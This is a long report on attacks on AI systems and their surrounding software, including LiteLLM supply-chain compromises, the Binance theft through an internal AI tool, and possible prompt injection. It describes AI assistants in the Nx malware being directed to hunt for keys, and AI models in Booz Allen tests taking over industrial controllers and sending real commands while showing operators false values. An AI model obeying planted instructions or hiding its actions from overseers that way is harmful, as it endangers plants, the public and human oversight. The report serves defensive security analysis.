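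The malicious package was public for a couple of hours, but some victims couldn't have known for almost five months that their keys were in the archive. Many of the files don't identify their owners, who may still not know.

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, signed images and publishing to PyPI without long-lived tokens. An attacker got past all of these measures in October.

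The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) recounts a company's own investigation of an attack. On 27 May someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The developers soon removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the whole organisation, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.

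LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account on one physical device in the office. That week, to get fixes out faster, the developers had let any two engineers approve a release. The attacker had already stolen two engineers' tokens. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen, and LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

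An outside researcher reported the release 27 minutes later, and PyPI withdrew it after 1 hour and 44 minutes. By then the attacker had been inside for 11 days. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Less than five hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

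### When each part works and the join doesn't

LiteLLM's key was an ordinary mistake that could have been fixed by cancelling the key. Ray, however, did what its documentation described. Its developers assumed that the network around it was safe, while many users assumed that a program they had just installed would be safe on any network. Testing Ray against its written specification would have found no fault.

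Software that contains a model has many weak points where its parts connect, because the model's output can be anything. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs, had an arithmetic component that asked the model to write each calculation as code, then ran whatever code the model wrote. The developers had treated the model's output as a trusted command, so anyone who could influence that output, for example by prompt injection, could run code on the server.

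LiteLLM's incident reports (2026) describe a leak of secret keys that happened without an attacker. Customers can add their own filters to check requests before they reach a model. Some filters returned the whole request, including its secret key, and LiteLLM logged whatever a filter returned, so the keys appeared in readable form in logs that administrators and monitoring staff could open. Neither the filters nor the logging was doing anything unusual. The company doesn't know how long this went on.

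In a plant, the dangerous assumptions concern the numbers that pass between the process and the model. Suppose that when a chlorine probe at the water works stops responding, SCADA keeps the last good value and marks it as old. The export to the detector copies the value but leaves out the mark, because the detector's supplier asked only for numbers. An attacker who cuts off the probe then leaves the detector with a steady 0.80 milligrams per litre, without falsifying any data. SCADA, the export and the detector all work as their manuals describe, but the detector raises no alarm unless it also checks for readings that never change.

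The same thing can happen with the numbers the model sends to the PLC. The dosing model recommends a dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together so the filters can remove it. The PLC accepts any dose from 0 to 80 milligrams per litre. An engineer chose that range years ago based on the pump's capacity, expecting an operator to work out a sensible dose. Suppose the river needs 20 when it is calm and 60 in a flood. If a false sensor reading makes a flooded river look calm, the model recommends 20. An operator who sees the same reading approves it, and the PLC accepts it because it is within the range. The water then reaches the filters with a third of the coagulant it needs.

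No supplier can patch this, because no supplier's product is faulty. Scanning tools won't report it either. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, they can't detect an attack on Ray, because Ray is designed to run other people's code. Someone at the plant has to be responsible for each connection as well as each machine. For every number that crosses a connection, that person should write down who could have changed it on the way and how old it is allowed to be.

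### Which ordinary security measures still work

Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that machines in one part can't freely reach machines in another, works here without any change. The ShadowRay attackers found their victims by searching the internet, so a firewall in front of a cluster would have kept them out whether or not Ray required a password.

Limits on outgoing connections are just as useful. The March version of LiteLLM sent the secrets it stole to a web address that resembled the project's own. A server limited to a short list of approved addresses would not have sent them, even with the malicious code running. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends such limits in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), which covers a similar theft in November. The limits are easier to apply in a plant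 than in a software company, because a detector's server has few good reasons to contact the outside world, while a programmer's laptop has hundreds.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its job requires. It also needs no adaptation for AI. If the GitHub token on LiteLLM's agent platform had allowed its holder only to propose changes, an engineer would have had to accept any the attacker proposed. Limiting the detector's account to reading the historian applies the same principle. Access should also expire. The Trivy token still worked three weeks after the theft, and the LiteLLM key still worked after four and a half months. Changing passwords after a break-in isn't always enough, because the code in the Microsoft package also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services.

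Signatures protect a file on its way from the developer to the user, and a plant should refuse any model or update whose signature or fingerprint doesn't match. But a signature shows only who made the file. In October, LiteLLM's own system signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have revealed the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attack was visible in the build records, which listed the repository with the extra hyphen. A user could have caught it by comparing that name with the usual one, though few people read build records. A supplier can also honestly sign a model that it trained on poisoned data.

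These cases complicate patching. Plants need security fixes for the libraries around their models, as they do for any software. But in March and October, the users at risk were those who always installed the newest version. PyPI suggests waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release, with an exception for security fixes. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid both attacks.

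Small utilities are slow to update, which helps against this kind of attack. A water works that installs the newest libraries by hand twice a year had about a one in 1,700 chance (2 × 152 ÷ 525,600) of doing so during the 152 minutes in March. A supplier whose pipeline installs them every hour would have fetched the malicious code two or three times. If that pipeline holds the password for the permanent connection into the water works, the attackers have it too. The water works should therefore put the waiting period and the fixed versions into its contract with the supplier, as well as into its own procedures.

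## Have such attacks been recorded?

The LiteLLM thefts and the captured Ray clusters are confirmed attacks on the software around AI models. Cases in which someone fooled, poisoned or hijacked a working model are harder to find, and the best-documented ones happened outside industrial plants.

### Two early cases

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels some of its case studies as real incidents and others as exercises by researchers. One real incident involved a Chinese tax system that used face recognition to check identities. From 2018, two people bought high-quality photographs and personal details on the black market and turned the photographs into moving video. Modified phones sent this video to the system in place of the camera's picture. With the access they gained, the two issued invoices from a shell company and collected about $77 million.

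The evidence that this attack worked is strong, because the money can be traced. But the face-matching model may have worked correctly, since the video did show the right person's face. The attackers exploited the assumption that the picture came from a live camera, much as an intruder at a water plant might replay old sensor readings.

The other case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files and many antivirus programs label them. Security companies can use those labels to train their own detectors. In 2020 researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one sample into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time. Some variants couldn't run, but antivirus programs still labelled them as that ransomware.

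ATLAS classifies this as poisoning, which fairly describes the uploads. However, the case study doesn't identify the person responsible, the motive or any detector that became worse as a result. It is good evidence that outsiders can pollute a shared source of training data, but weak evidence that anyone has damaged a working model this way.

### The Binance theft

In the largest case, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. They had used one of its internal AI tools nine days earlier. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, but North Korea denies involvement.

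Most details come from Binance's initial report of 3 November, which outside experts have not yet reviewed. The table follows the summaries in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The letters stand for three engineers whom Binance did not name.

| Date | What happened | Part played by AI |
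|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who helped to run the wallet systems, looked for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software | Bait |
| September | A fake recruiter interviewed engineer B, who downloaded a coding "assignment" containing malware onto a company computer | None reported |
| 20 October | From B's computer, the attackers took control of the computers of A and of engineer C, who wrote wallet software | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
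| After that | On A's computer they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers | None reported |
| 29 October | They logged in to C's computer with credentials stolen from A, deployed a container and ran the script that began the theft | None reported |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced A's computer and reset the passwords. By then the attackers had learned what A did and who A's colleagues were, so they knew whose computers to target in October.

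The last step didn't require the wallet's secret key. Binance's preliminary finding is that the attackers gained access to the internal service that signs its transactions and used it to authorise a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to act for one of Binance's internet-connected wallets. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and the company promised to cover its users' losses.

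### What the AI tool did

The tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. They had entered the company through B's computer, but the token they needed was on A's. Security staff call this lateral movement, and attackers have many conventional ways of doing it.

Binance hasn't explained how the tool made the move possible. According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the larger figure is in Australian dollars), the company's report specified neither what the tool was nor how the attackers used it to control the laptops. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" fits several explanations:

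- The tool may have had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, so that anyone logged in as B could simply ask it to. This would be an integration flaw, and the model would have been working as designed.
- The attackers may have planted instructions in a file or message that the tool later read on behalf of A and C. This would be indirect prompt injection.
- They may have changed the tool's own code or settings, as the thieves did with LiteLLM.

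Each explanation would call for a different repair. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but that response would fit all three. The theft is therefore confirmed only as an attack *through* an AI system. Until Binance publishes more, nobody outside the investigation can say whether the attackers deceived a model.

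Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new part of the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other parts as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal says security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools companies already use. Segal calls this the first large incident to raise that question in public.

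The timeline supports Segal's list. The claim about novelty is only partly right, because there was a smaller precedent. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. Wiz and other security companies documented at the time that the code instructed AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. The Binance attack was new in the scale of the loss and in that the tool belonged to the company's internal systems.

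The same argument can also make the AI tool seem less important. If it merely passed on commands, an ordinary remote-administration program with the same permissions would have served the attackers just as well. The theft could also have failed at several points that had nothing to do with AI. For example, without the token on A's computer, the attackers could not have deployed anything by controlling that computer. In practice, a water company needs to know which other computers its maintenance assistant can reach when an impostor is logged in.

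### Attackers who bring their own AI

The attackers who targeted Binance used the victim's tool against it. Other attackers use their own AI models, so protecting the victim's model does nothing to stop them.

The best-known example near a water system comes from Mexico. In May 2026, the OT security company Dragos reported an intrusion into the networks of several Mexican government organisations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* recounts that the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map those networks. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route into OT, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI did not invent a new method of attack, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find a target and plan an approach.

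Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works on cybersecurity, tested how much further such an attack could go. Its laboratory in Virginia built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, sensors and a robotic arm. The researchers told leading AI models the boundaries of the network but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the outer barrier to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it, paused for the human approval that the rules required before any physical action, and then moved it.

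In the SCADA test, a single server had open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the AI had found. The AI identified a way to send those controllers real commands while showing operators false values. An anomaly detector that took its readings from the same server could receive the false values too.

Some of the test results were reassuring. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so conventional precautions still apply. But a testbed has no operators on shift who might question a change in pump speed, and the researchers chose both the equipment and the objectives.

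Not every model is this capable. Frenos, another security company, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan of attack on an industrial system. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%, and the best American open-weight model in 5%. Frenos didn't name the models, which makes the result hard to check. It also gave them information about the targets and asked only for plans, so its test was easier than Booz Allen's in both respects. But Frenos used a simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects better tools would have improved the scores.

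Incident databases can mix attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers thefts of more than $600 million and describes North Korean-linked groups that used AI for deepfakes, deception and automated searches for vulnerabilities. The monitor classed the story as an AI incident because AI helped the thieves, but the summary describes no attack on a victim's model. Counting such entries to estimate how often attackers fool models would give far too high a number.

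### Water, power and manufacturing

Cyberattacks have caused real damage in industry. Besides the 2026 attacks on American water utilities, Help Net Security mentions one that shut down a gas-turbine power plant in the United Kingdom for four days. Nobody has publicly linked any of these incidents to AI, as either the attackers' tool or their target. Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for more than a month in autumn 2025 because it had shut down its IT systems to contain the damage from a cyberattack.

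None of these accounts describes a confirmed attack on a model inside an industrial control system, but they cover only a handful of well-publicised incidents, so they don't rule one out. Apruzzese and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database also found no incident caused by adversarial examples in any industry, but it dates from 2022. The evidence that attackers can fool a plant's detector therefore still comes from the experiments with simulations, recordings and testbeds.

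### How much does the missing record prove?

A lockout is hard to miss, but an attack that makes a model give wrong outputs may look like drift or a fouled probe. If a technician cleans the probe, an engineer retrains the detector and the plant closes the work order, the attack is recorded as maintenance, even though nobody at the plant has hidden anything.

Suppose attackers had fooled models at 20 plants and each case had a 5% chance of being recognised and made public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each case had a 50% chance, as might be true of lockouts, that figure would be about one in a million. At 5%, it would take 59 attacks for the chance of at least one public case to reach 95%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, so a lack of reports is much better evidence against frequent lockouts than against fooled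 models.

The lack of reports isn't evidence that hidden attacks are common. The attackers who disrupted water systems in 2026 did so without touching a model, so they had little reason to attack one. Serious harm also brings investigators, who make discovery much more likely. The missing reports are therefore reasonable evidence against a disaster caused by a fooled model, but weak evidence against failed attempts, rehearsals and slow damage such as extra wear on a pump.

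Investigators also need records that a plant may not have. To find out why the detector at the imaginary water works missed a fault, an engineer needs the exact readings it received, the version of the model in use that day and a separate record of the process, such as hand tests. Monthly retraining replaces the model and its threshold, so if the plant keeps only the current version, the one that missed the fault can be gone within a month. Companies that don't monitor their models for attacks have little reason to keep old versions.

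The Binance case shows how an early account can leave out the AI even when investigators are looking hard. On 30 October, the day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI in the attack. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi also saw "no sign" of it. Both statements were fair on the day, but four days later Binance disclosed its internal tool's part in the theft. A small utility that briefly lost pressure probably would not pay for such a thorough investigation, so its first account might be the only one.

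People can also have personal reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that to report a suspected fake job interview, an employee has to admit using a company laptop to interview for another job. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. The remedy is for a company to promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. A technician who pasted a stranger's document into the maintenance assistant would need the same promise.

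Reporting laws fill only part of the gap. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, under a detailed rule that the agency has to write. CISA's April 2024 draft of the rule focused on effects, such as a serious impact on the safety of operational systems or a disruption of services. Those terms are broad enough to include an attack on an AI model that harmed a plant, but the draft's examples of causes were conventional, such as ransomware, denial of service and the compromise of a supplier.

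The 72 hours begin when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. A company that blames the probe doesn't believe this, so it has nothing to report. The draft's definition would also exclude attempts that did no serious harm. The draft covered only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. This would exempt most of the country's community water systems, though the exempt systems serve only a small share of the population.

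Even if a company reports an attack, the information made public might not be useful to other plants. The act exempts companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests and requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. Those findings could still distinguish attacks on AI models from attacks that used them, if CISA asks companies which kind they suffered.

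## Why do developers rate these risks below ordinary software flaws?

A plant can report an attack on a model only if someone there suspects one. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have asked the people who build and protect models whether they look for such attacks. Most did not, and many had never heard of them. Only some of their reasons are good. For example, a company with little money may be right to spend it on passwords and firewalls first.

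### What practitioners told researchers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a model developer and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations for Microsoft. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only five had working knowledge of attacks on models and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

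The researchers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes and model theft six. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain, flaws in software libraries or altered physical objects such as road signs. Each organisation could name only one attack, so a zero doesn't prove that nobody had thought of it. (The votes also add up to 29.)

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, used an online questionnaire that briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, so that respondents could recognize attacks they knew by other names. According to Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, 24% of respondents had heard of none of the four, although almost two thirds rated security as important or very important. Awareness was correlated with years of machine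 learning experience but not with academic education. Later papers give different sample sizes, 83 in one and 72 in another.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their machine-learning systems and mark where someone could attack. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One said that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used to carry out evasion, although evasion only involves altering an input. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four said the problem belonged to a client or another team. Participants accepted without question that ordinary threats such as stolen passwords were real. But one, from a cybersecurity company, had seen criminals commit semi-automated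 fraud through gaps in AI systems, though the criminals probably didn't know that researchers had a name for it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About half rated the chance of an attack on their AI within 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Twenty-four people said that someone had already got round their AI, but only five described something the researchers could classify as evasion or poisoning. The others described data breaches or stolen computing power, or gave no details. People who already knew about machine-learning security rated individual attacks as more worrying. Some respondents said they were greatly concerned about an attack the researchers had made up, so a single person's rating doesn't mean much, but on average respondents rated it well below the real ones.

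For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork through an advertisement that didn't mention security. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models. One had tested a model against such attacks, and none monitored a running model for them.

A smaller 2026 study by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom the researchers had met at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on models was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. The evidence for that contrast is thin. The p-value, the chance of seeing so strong a link if none existed, was 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security and 0.056 and 0.101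 for the two about machine learning. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so one of the machine-learning results only just missed it. The researchers also ran six of these tests, and a common correction for multiple tests would lower the cut-off to 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The larger 2022 survey is consistent with the link to security, because respondents from IT security companies rated backdoors and evasion as more relevant than others did.

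In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three published AI threat-modeling methods to one small company's system, in which language models read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports. They compared the results with the OWASP Foundation's list of ten main risks to language-model applications, nine of which applied to the system. The best method found threats in four of the nine categories, and one method missed prompt injection. None identified supply-chain risks or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Seven members of the development team read the results, and one said of data leaking through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

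### Who is missing from the samples

Few of these people work on critical processes, as the mix in four of the studies shows.

| Study | Sample | Participants from or near critical processes |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | 5 in healthcare, 4 in government, 2 banks |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | 3 in healthcare, all at one company |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people | 18 in healthcare, 7 in finance and insurance |
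| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | 1 in banking, 1 in telecoms, 1 classifying oil and gas reserves |

The closest study of people who run plants is *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), based on Fung, Zeng and Bauer's interviews with 18 people who work on protecting industrial control systems. The interviews covered why plants rarely use AI to detect attacks, not whether anyone might attack the AI. The obstacles included limited data and low trust in vendors' technology. That distrust could protect a plant, because an operator who doubts the detector is less likely to assume that no alarm means no attack. But developers and operators may think quite differently, so the studies describe the developers who might build a detector for a water works better than the operators who would monitor it.

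### A test score is an average

Developers judge a model on data that they kept out of training. Nearly everyone Mink and colleagues interviewed did this automatically, with measures such as the F1 score. Those measures average over the inputs that the process happens to produce:

test error = average over the test data of [f(x) ≠ y]

The bracket counts 1 if the model's answer *f*(*x*) differs from the right answer *y*, and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker replaces *x* with the worst input they are able to supply. If *A*(*x*) is the set of inputs they could put in its place, the error becomes

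error under attack = average over the test data of the largest [f(x′) ≠ y] for any x′ in A(x)

If an attacker can also leave an input unchanged, a model's error rate under attack is at least as high as its error rate on ordinary inputs, but developers can't tell from the ordinary rate how much higher it is. For example, Gmail's file-sorting model did very well on ordinary files, yet changing a few bytes was usually enough to mislead it.

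An attacker can exploit this without any mathematics. Suppose the anomaly detector at the imaginary water works catches 190 of 200 recorded faults, a score of 95%, and all ten misses happened while staff were washing a filter, when flows fluctuate. Faults occur at all hours, so 95% is a fair estimate of how many the detector will catch. But an intruder who finds the pattern in a stolen copy of the historian can wait for the next filter wash, and the detector will miss the attack every time.

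Some developers do try to break their models by hand. One data scientist told Mink et al. about promising colleagues a treat for finding an input that broke the model, and others tried negative numbers, huge numbers or very complex sentences. These tests find crashes and careless handling of odd inputs, but they are unlikely to find the inputs an attacker wants, which look normal and still get the wrong answer.

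### No number and no patch

A flaw found in ordinary software gets a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database and usually a severity score out of 10. A security analyst can check whether the company uses the product, and the vendor's patch usually fixes the flaw. Kumar and colleagues found no equivalent process for AI models. Companies couldn't scan their models for known weaknesses, and nobody knew how to score one. Developers who retrained a model also couldn't be sure they had removed the old weakness, since attacks often transfer between models. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users taught it to post abuse, but a plant can't always switch off its model.

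This affects what people work on. A scan of the detector's server at the water works might list thirty numbered flaws in order of severity. It would not list an alarm threshold raised by poisoned records, because that isn't a known defect in any product. Staff could do their job properly by fixing all thirty flaws and never look at the threshold. The team in the 2026 threat-modelling study recognised the problem, and one member wanted the method connected to the company's tickets, the list of tasks developers work from.

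Developers also trust routine software security work because it has measurable results. According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2001 computer worm called Code Red got into Microsoft's server software through an error in a single line of code. In January 2002 the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix its known security bugs, then made security checks a regular part of development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. No developer can yet show a similar result for AI models.

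This has partly improved since 2020. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue now gives security staff roughly the searchable list of attacks that the Microsoft researchers wanted. Flaws in the libraries around models also get CVE numbers, though a flaw can have a number and no patch, as with the missing password in Ray.

### Work that falls between teams

A poisoning attack enters through data that one group manages and does its harm months later in a control room that another group runs. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they didn't know how other teams collected or protected the data, and a data engineer didn't know what the models would need. A manager at a company that served banks had never worked on a project with the information security team. When the researchers asked who should protect the models, participants named the web developers, the IT department, a security programmer and the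 owner of the company. Only one participant's company had a team to protect them.

Companies also leave the problem to their suppliers. In the interviews by Kumar and colleagues, one organisation that rented models from a cloud service expected the service to make them robust to attack. Security analysts often assumed that the popular free libraries for building models had already passed tests against such attacks because large companies publish them. But a well-built library can still produce a model that is easy to fool.

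Industrial plants involve even more teams. In an interview study of industrial control systems that doesn't cover AI, Zanutto, Shreeve and colleagues describe security staff who have to satisfy managers, control engineers, office IT and field operators at once. They point out that diagrams such as the Purdue model hide these relationships. At the water works, a control engineer looks after the historian, IT manages the accounts, a data analyst runs the retraining and a supplier wrote the detector. To notice that the detector's account can write to the historian, and that this matters, someone has to know both how the accounts work and how the detector learns, and none of the four knows both.

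The people who would be harmed are often outside the company. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 AI experts judged the public and AI users to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with them.

### What the training leaves out

Participants in the Upwork interviews mostly learned what a project, employer or degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across attacks on models at university, and none could describe a defence concretely. Research papers were the main detailed source, but one participant estimated that only one practitioner in ten could read them. Podcasts and blogs reached more people but focused on the attacks and contained little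 advice on how to respond.

Developers who know about these attacks can still underestimate them because they misunderstand what an attacker needs. One engineer, whose company's models answered outside queries over the internet, believed that an attacker could use adversarial examples only after getting deep into the company's own systems. But a black-box attacker can work from the model's answers alone. The researchers gave every participant a definition and several examples of attacks, yet some still misunderstood what an attacker needed until they had talked it through.

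Teaching alone may not change much, because people tend to do what they are asked to do. Boenisch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which computer science students put working features before security and used protective measures much more often when the task explicitly called for them. In Mink and colleagues' interviews, the exception was a data scientist at a defence contractor who saw attacks on models "all the time". Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

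### Failures that look like noise

Models often make mistakes, so an attack that causes one more doesn't stand out. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, six of the people who considered evasion relevant said it wasn't a security issue, and one suggested overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. Two respondents described self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous paths, but doubted anyone had caused this on purpose. Another saw a malware detector get worse after one family of malware flooded its data, and blamed a badly configured filter.

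Engineers who blame drift for unexplained misses may all have been right, which makes the habit hard to correct. Suppose one unexplained miss in 200 is really an attack. An engineer who always blames drift will be right 99.5% of the time but will never find an attack, so nothing in their experience will suggest the rule is wrong.

In the same survey, organisations that had been attacked had more protective measures in place. A company that records attacks as drift does not know it has been attacked, so it has less reason to protect itself. Monitoring for ordinary problems does catch some attacks, especially crude poisoning that makes a model visibly worse. One of Mink and colleagues' participants compared current data with data from a month earlier, which is a sensible check for drift, but slow poisoning is designed to pass that kind of comparison.

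### Random faults and chosen ones

Plant engineers think about failure more carefully than most software developers, but their usual methods assume that equipment fails by chance. CISA uses "safety" in OT to mean functional safety, which is about equipment not physically harming people. A standard way to achieve it is to duplicate important parts. If a chlorine probe gives a false reading for one hour in 1,000, and a second probe fails independently at the same rate, both will be wrong for one hour in a million, or about once in 114 years.

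An attacker who takes over the one PLC that collects both probes' readings can make both wrong in the same hour. Multiplying the probes' separate failure probabilities then no longer gives the right risk, and the second probe adds almost no protection. Safety engineers do allow for common causes, such as a lightning strike that damages both probes, but they estimate how often those happen from past records. Those records don't account for an attacker who can choose to cause a fault during a night shift in the middle of a flood, when it does the most damage and staff have the least time to check it.

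A model makes this mismatch worse because its errors depend on its inputs, which an intruder may be able to choose. If the detector misses 5% of faults, a safety analysis might multiply that 5% by the chance of a dosing fault. But if an intruder stops the pump only after finding readings that the detector accepts, the chance of a miss is close to 100%.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. No study included interviews with safety engineers about it, so the argument is based on how those engineers' methods work. The closest support comes from the 2022 survey, whose respondents often treated accidental and deliberate failures as the same thing.

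### The case that developers are right

Developers have good reasons to put ordinary security first. Apruzzese and colleagues found that attackers tend to choose the method that takes the least effort, and nobody has confirmed an attack on a model inside an industrial control system. One respondent to the 2022 survey said that conventional attacks also work against AI and still seemed to be the most common. Many others dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and the later survey of real access conditions suggests that outsiders usually can't.

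Defences also have bigger drawbacks than security researchers sometimes admit. Adversarial training, for example, made the Gmail model much worse at sorting ordinary files. Around two thirds of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. One participant in the Upwork interviews said that a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy because it would lose money. The data scientist at the defence contractor thought that proper protection needed three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Even then, researchers might break the defence a year later.

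Practitioners may understand the problem better than researchers in one respect. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners thought about whole workflows, often with several models and much ordinary software, while most research papers attack a single model on its own. The LiteLLM thefts and the ShadowRay attacks came through this kind of surrounding software.

A rough calculation shows how a small utility might set its priorities. All the figures in the table are invented.

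| Measure | Yearly chance of the attack | Loss if it happens | Share of the risk removed | Cost | Yearly loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the PLCs off the open internet | 10% | $500,000 | All | $5,000 | $10 |
| Buy a detector that resists poisoning better | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | Half | $40,000 | $0.13 |
| Limit the detector's account to reading the historian | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | Half | $250 | $20 |

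The first two rows support the developers' rating. Securing the PLCs is about 80 times better value than replacing the detector, even though the loss from poisoning is four times as large.

### Where that reasoning fails

The last row of the table has the same rare attack as the second, but its measure is the best value of the three because it costs so little that the low probability hardly matters. Developers who rank risks will put poisoning at the bottom and never get to it, even though an afternoon's work on an account would come near the top if they ranked measures instead.

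The argument about access also depends on who the attacker is. A respondent in healthcare told Grosse and colleagues that interference was very unlikely because the training data came from the company's own clinical studies. That is a good argument about outsiders, but another respondent in the same survey described sabotage by people who already had access. A partner's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

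Some models are designed to take input from strangers, and for these a conventional break-in isn't clearly cheaper than an attack through the model. Suppose a convincing false supplier manual costs an attacker $5,000 in skilled work, while breaking into a utility costs $2,000. The break-in is cheaper if the attacker has one target, but emailing the same manual to 500 utilities with similar assistants lowers its cost to $10 per utility. Firewalls don't help much, because staff want to receive supplier manuals.

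The risk can also grow as a plant comes to depend on the model. A detector that only supplements existing alarms can fail without much harm. If managers cut back on hand tests because the detector has worked well, fooling it causes a greater loss, even though the model hasn't changed. The security budget is unlikely to increase in response, since the person who decides on hand tests probably doesn't set that budget.

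The most serious objection is that many of the people in these studies had never compared these risks with ordinary software flaws. A quarter of one sample had heard of none of the attacks on the list, and nearly half of another didn't know the subject existed. Their companies may have the right priorities only by luck. Unlike a company that weighed the risk and ranked it second, they would have no reason to reassess it when a new assistant starts reading emails from strangers.

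### Risks that developers most often miss

- Malicious libraries and model files. No organisation in the 2020 interviews picked them as its main worry, and none of the three threat-modelling methods in the 2026 trial covered the supply chain. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.
- Assistants with too much authority. The same three methods also missed this one. The over-powerful token on LiteLLM's agent platform is an example of the cost.
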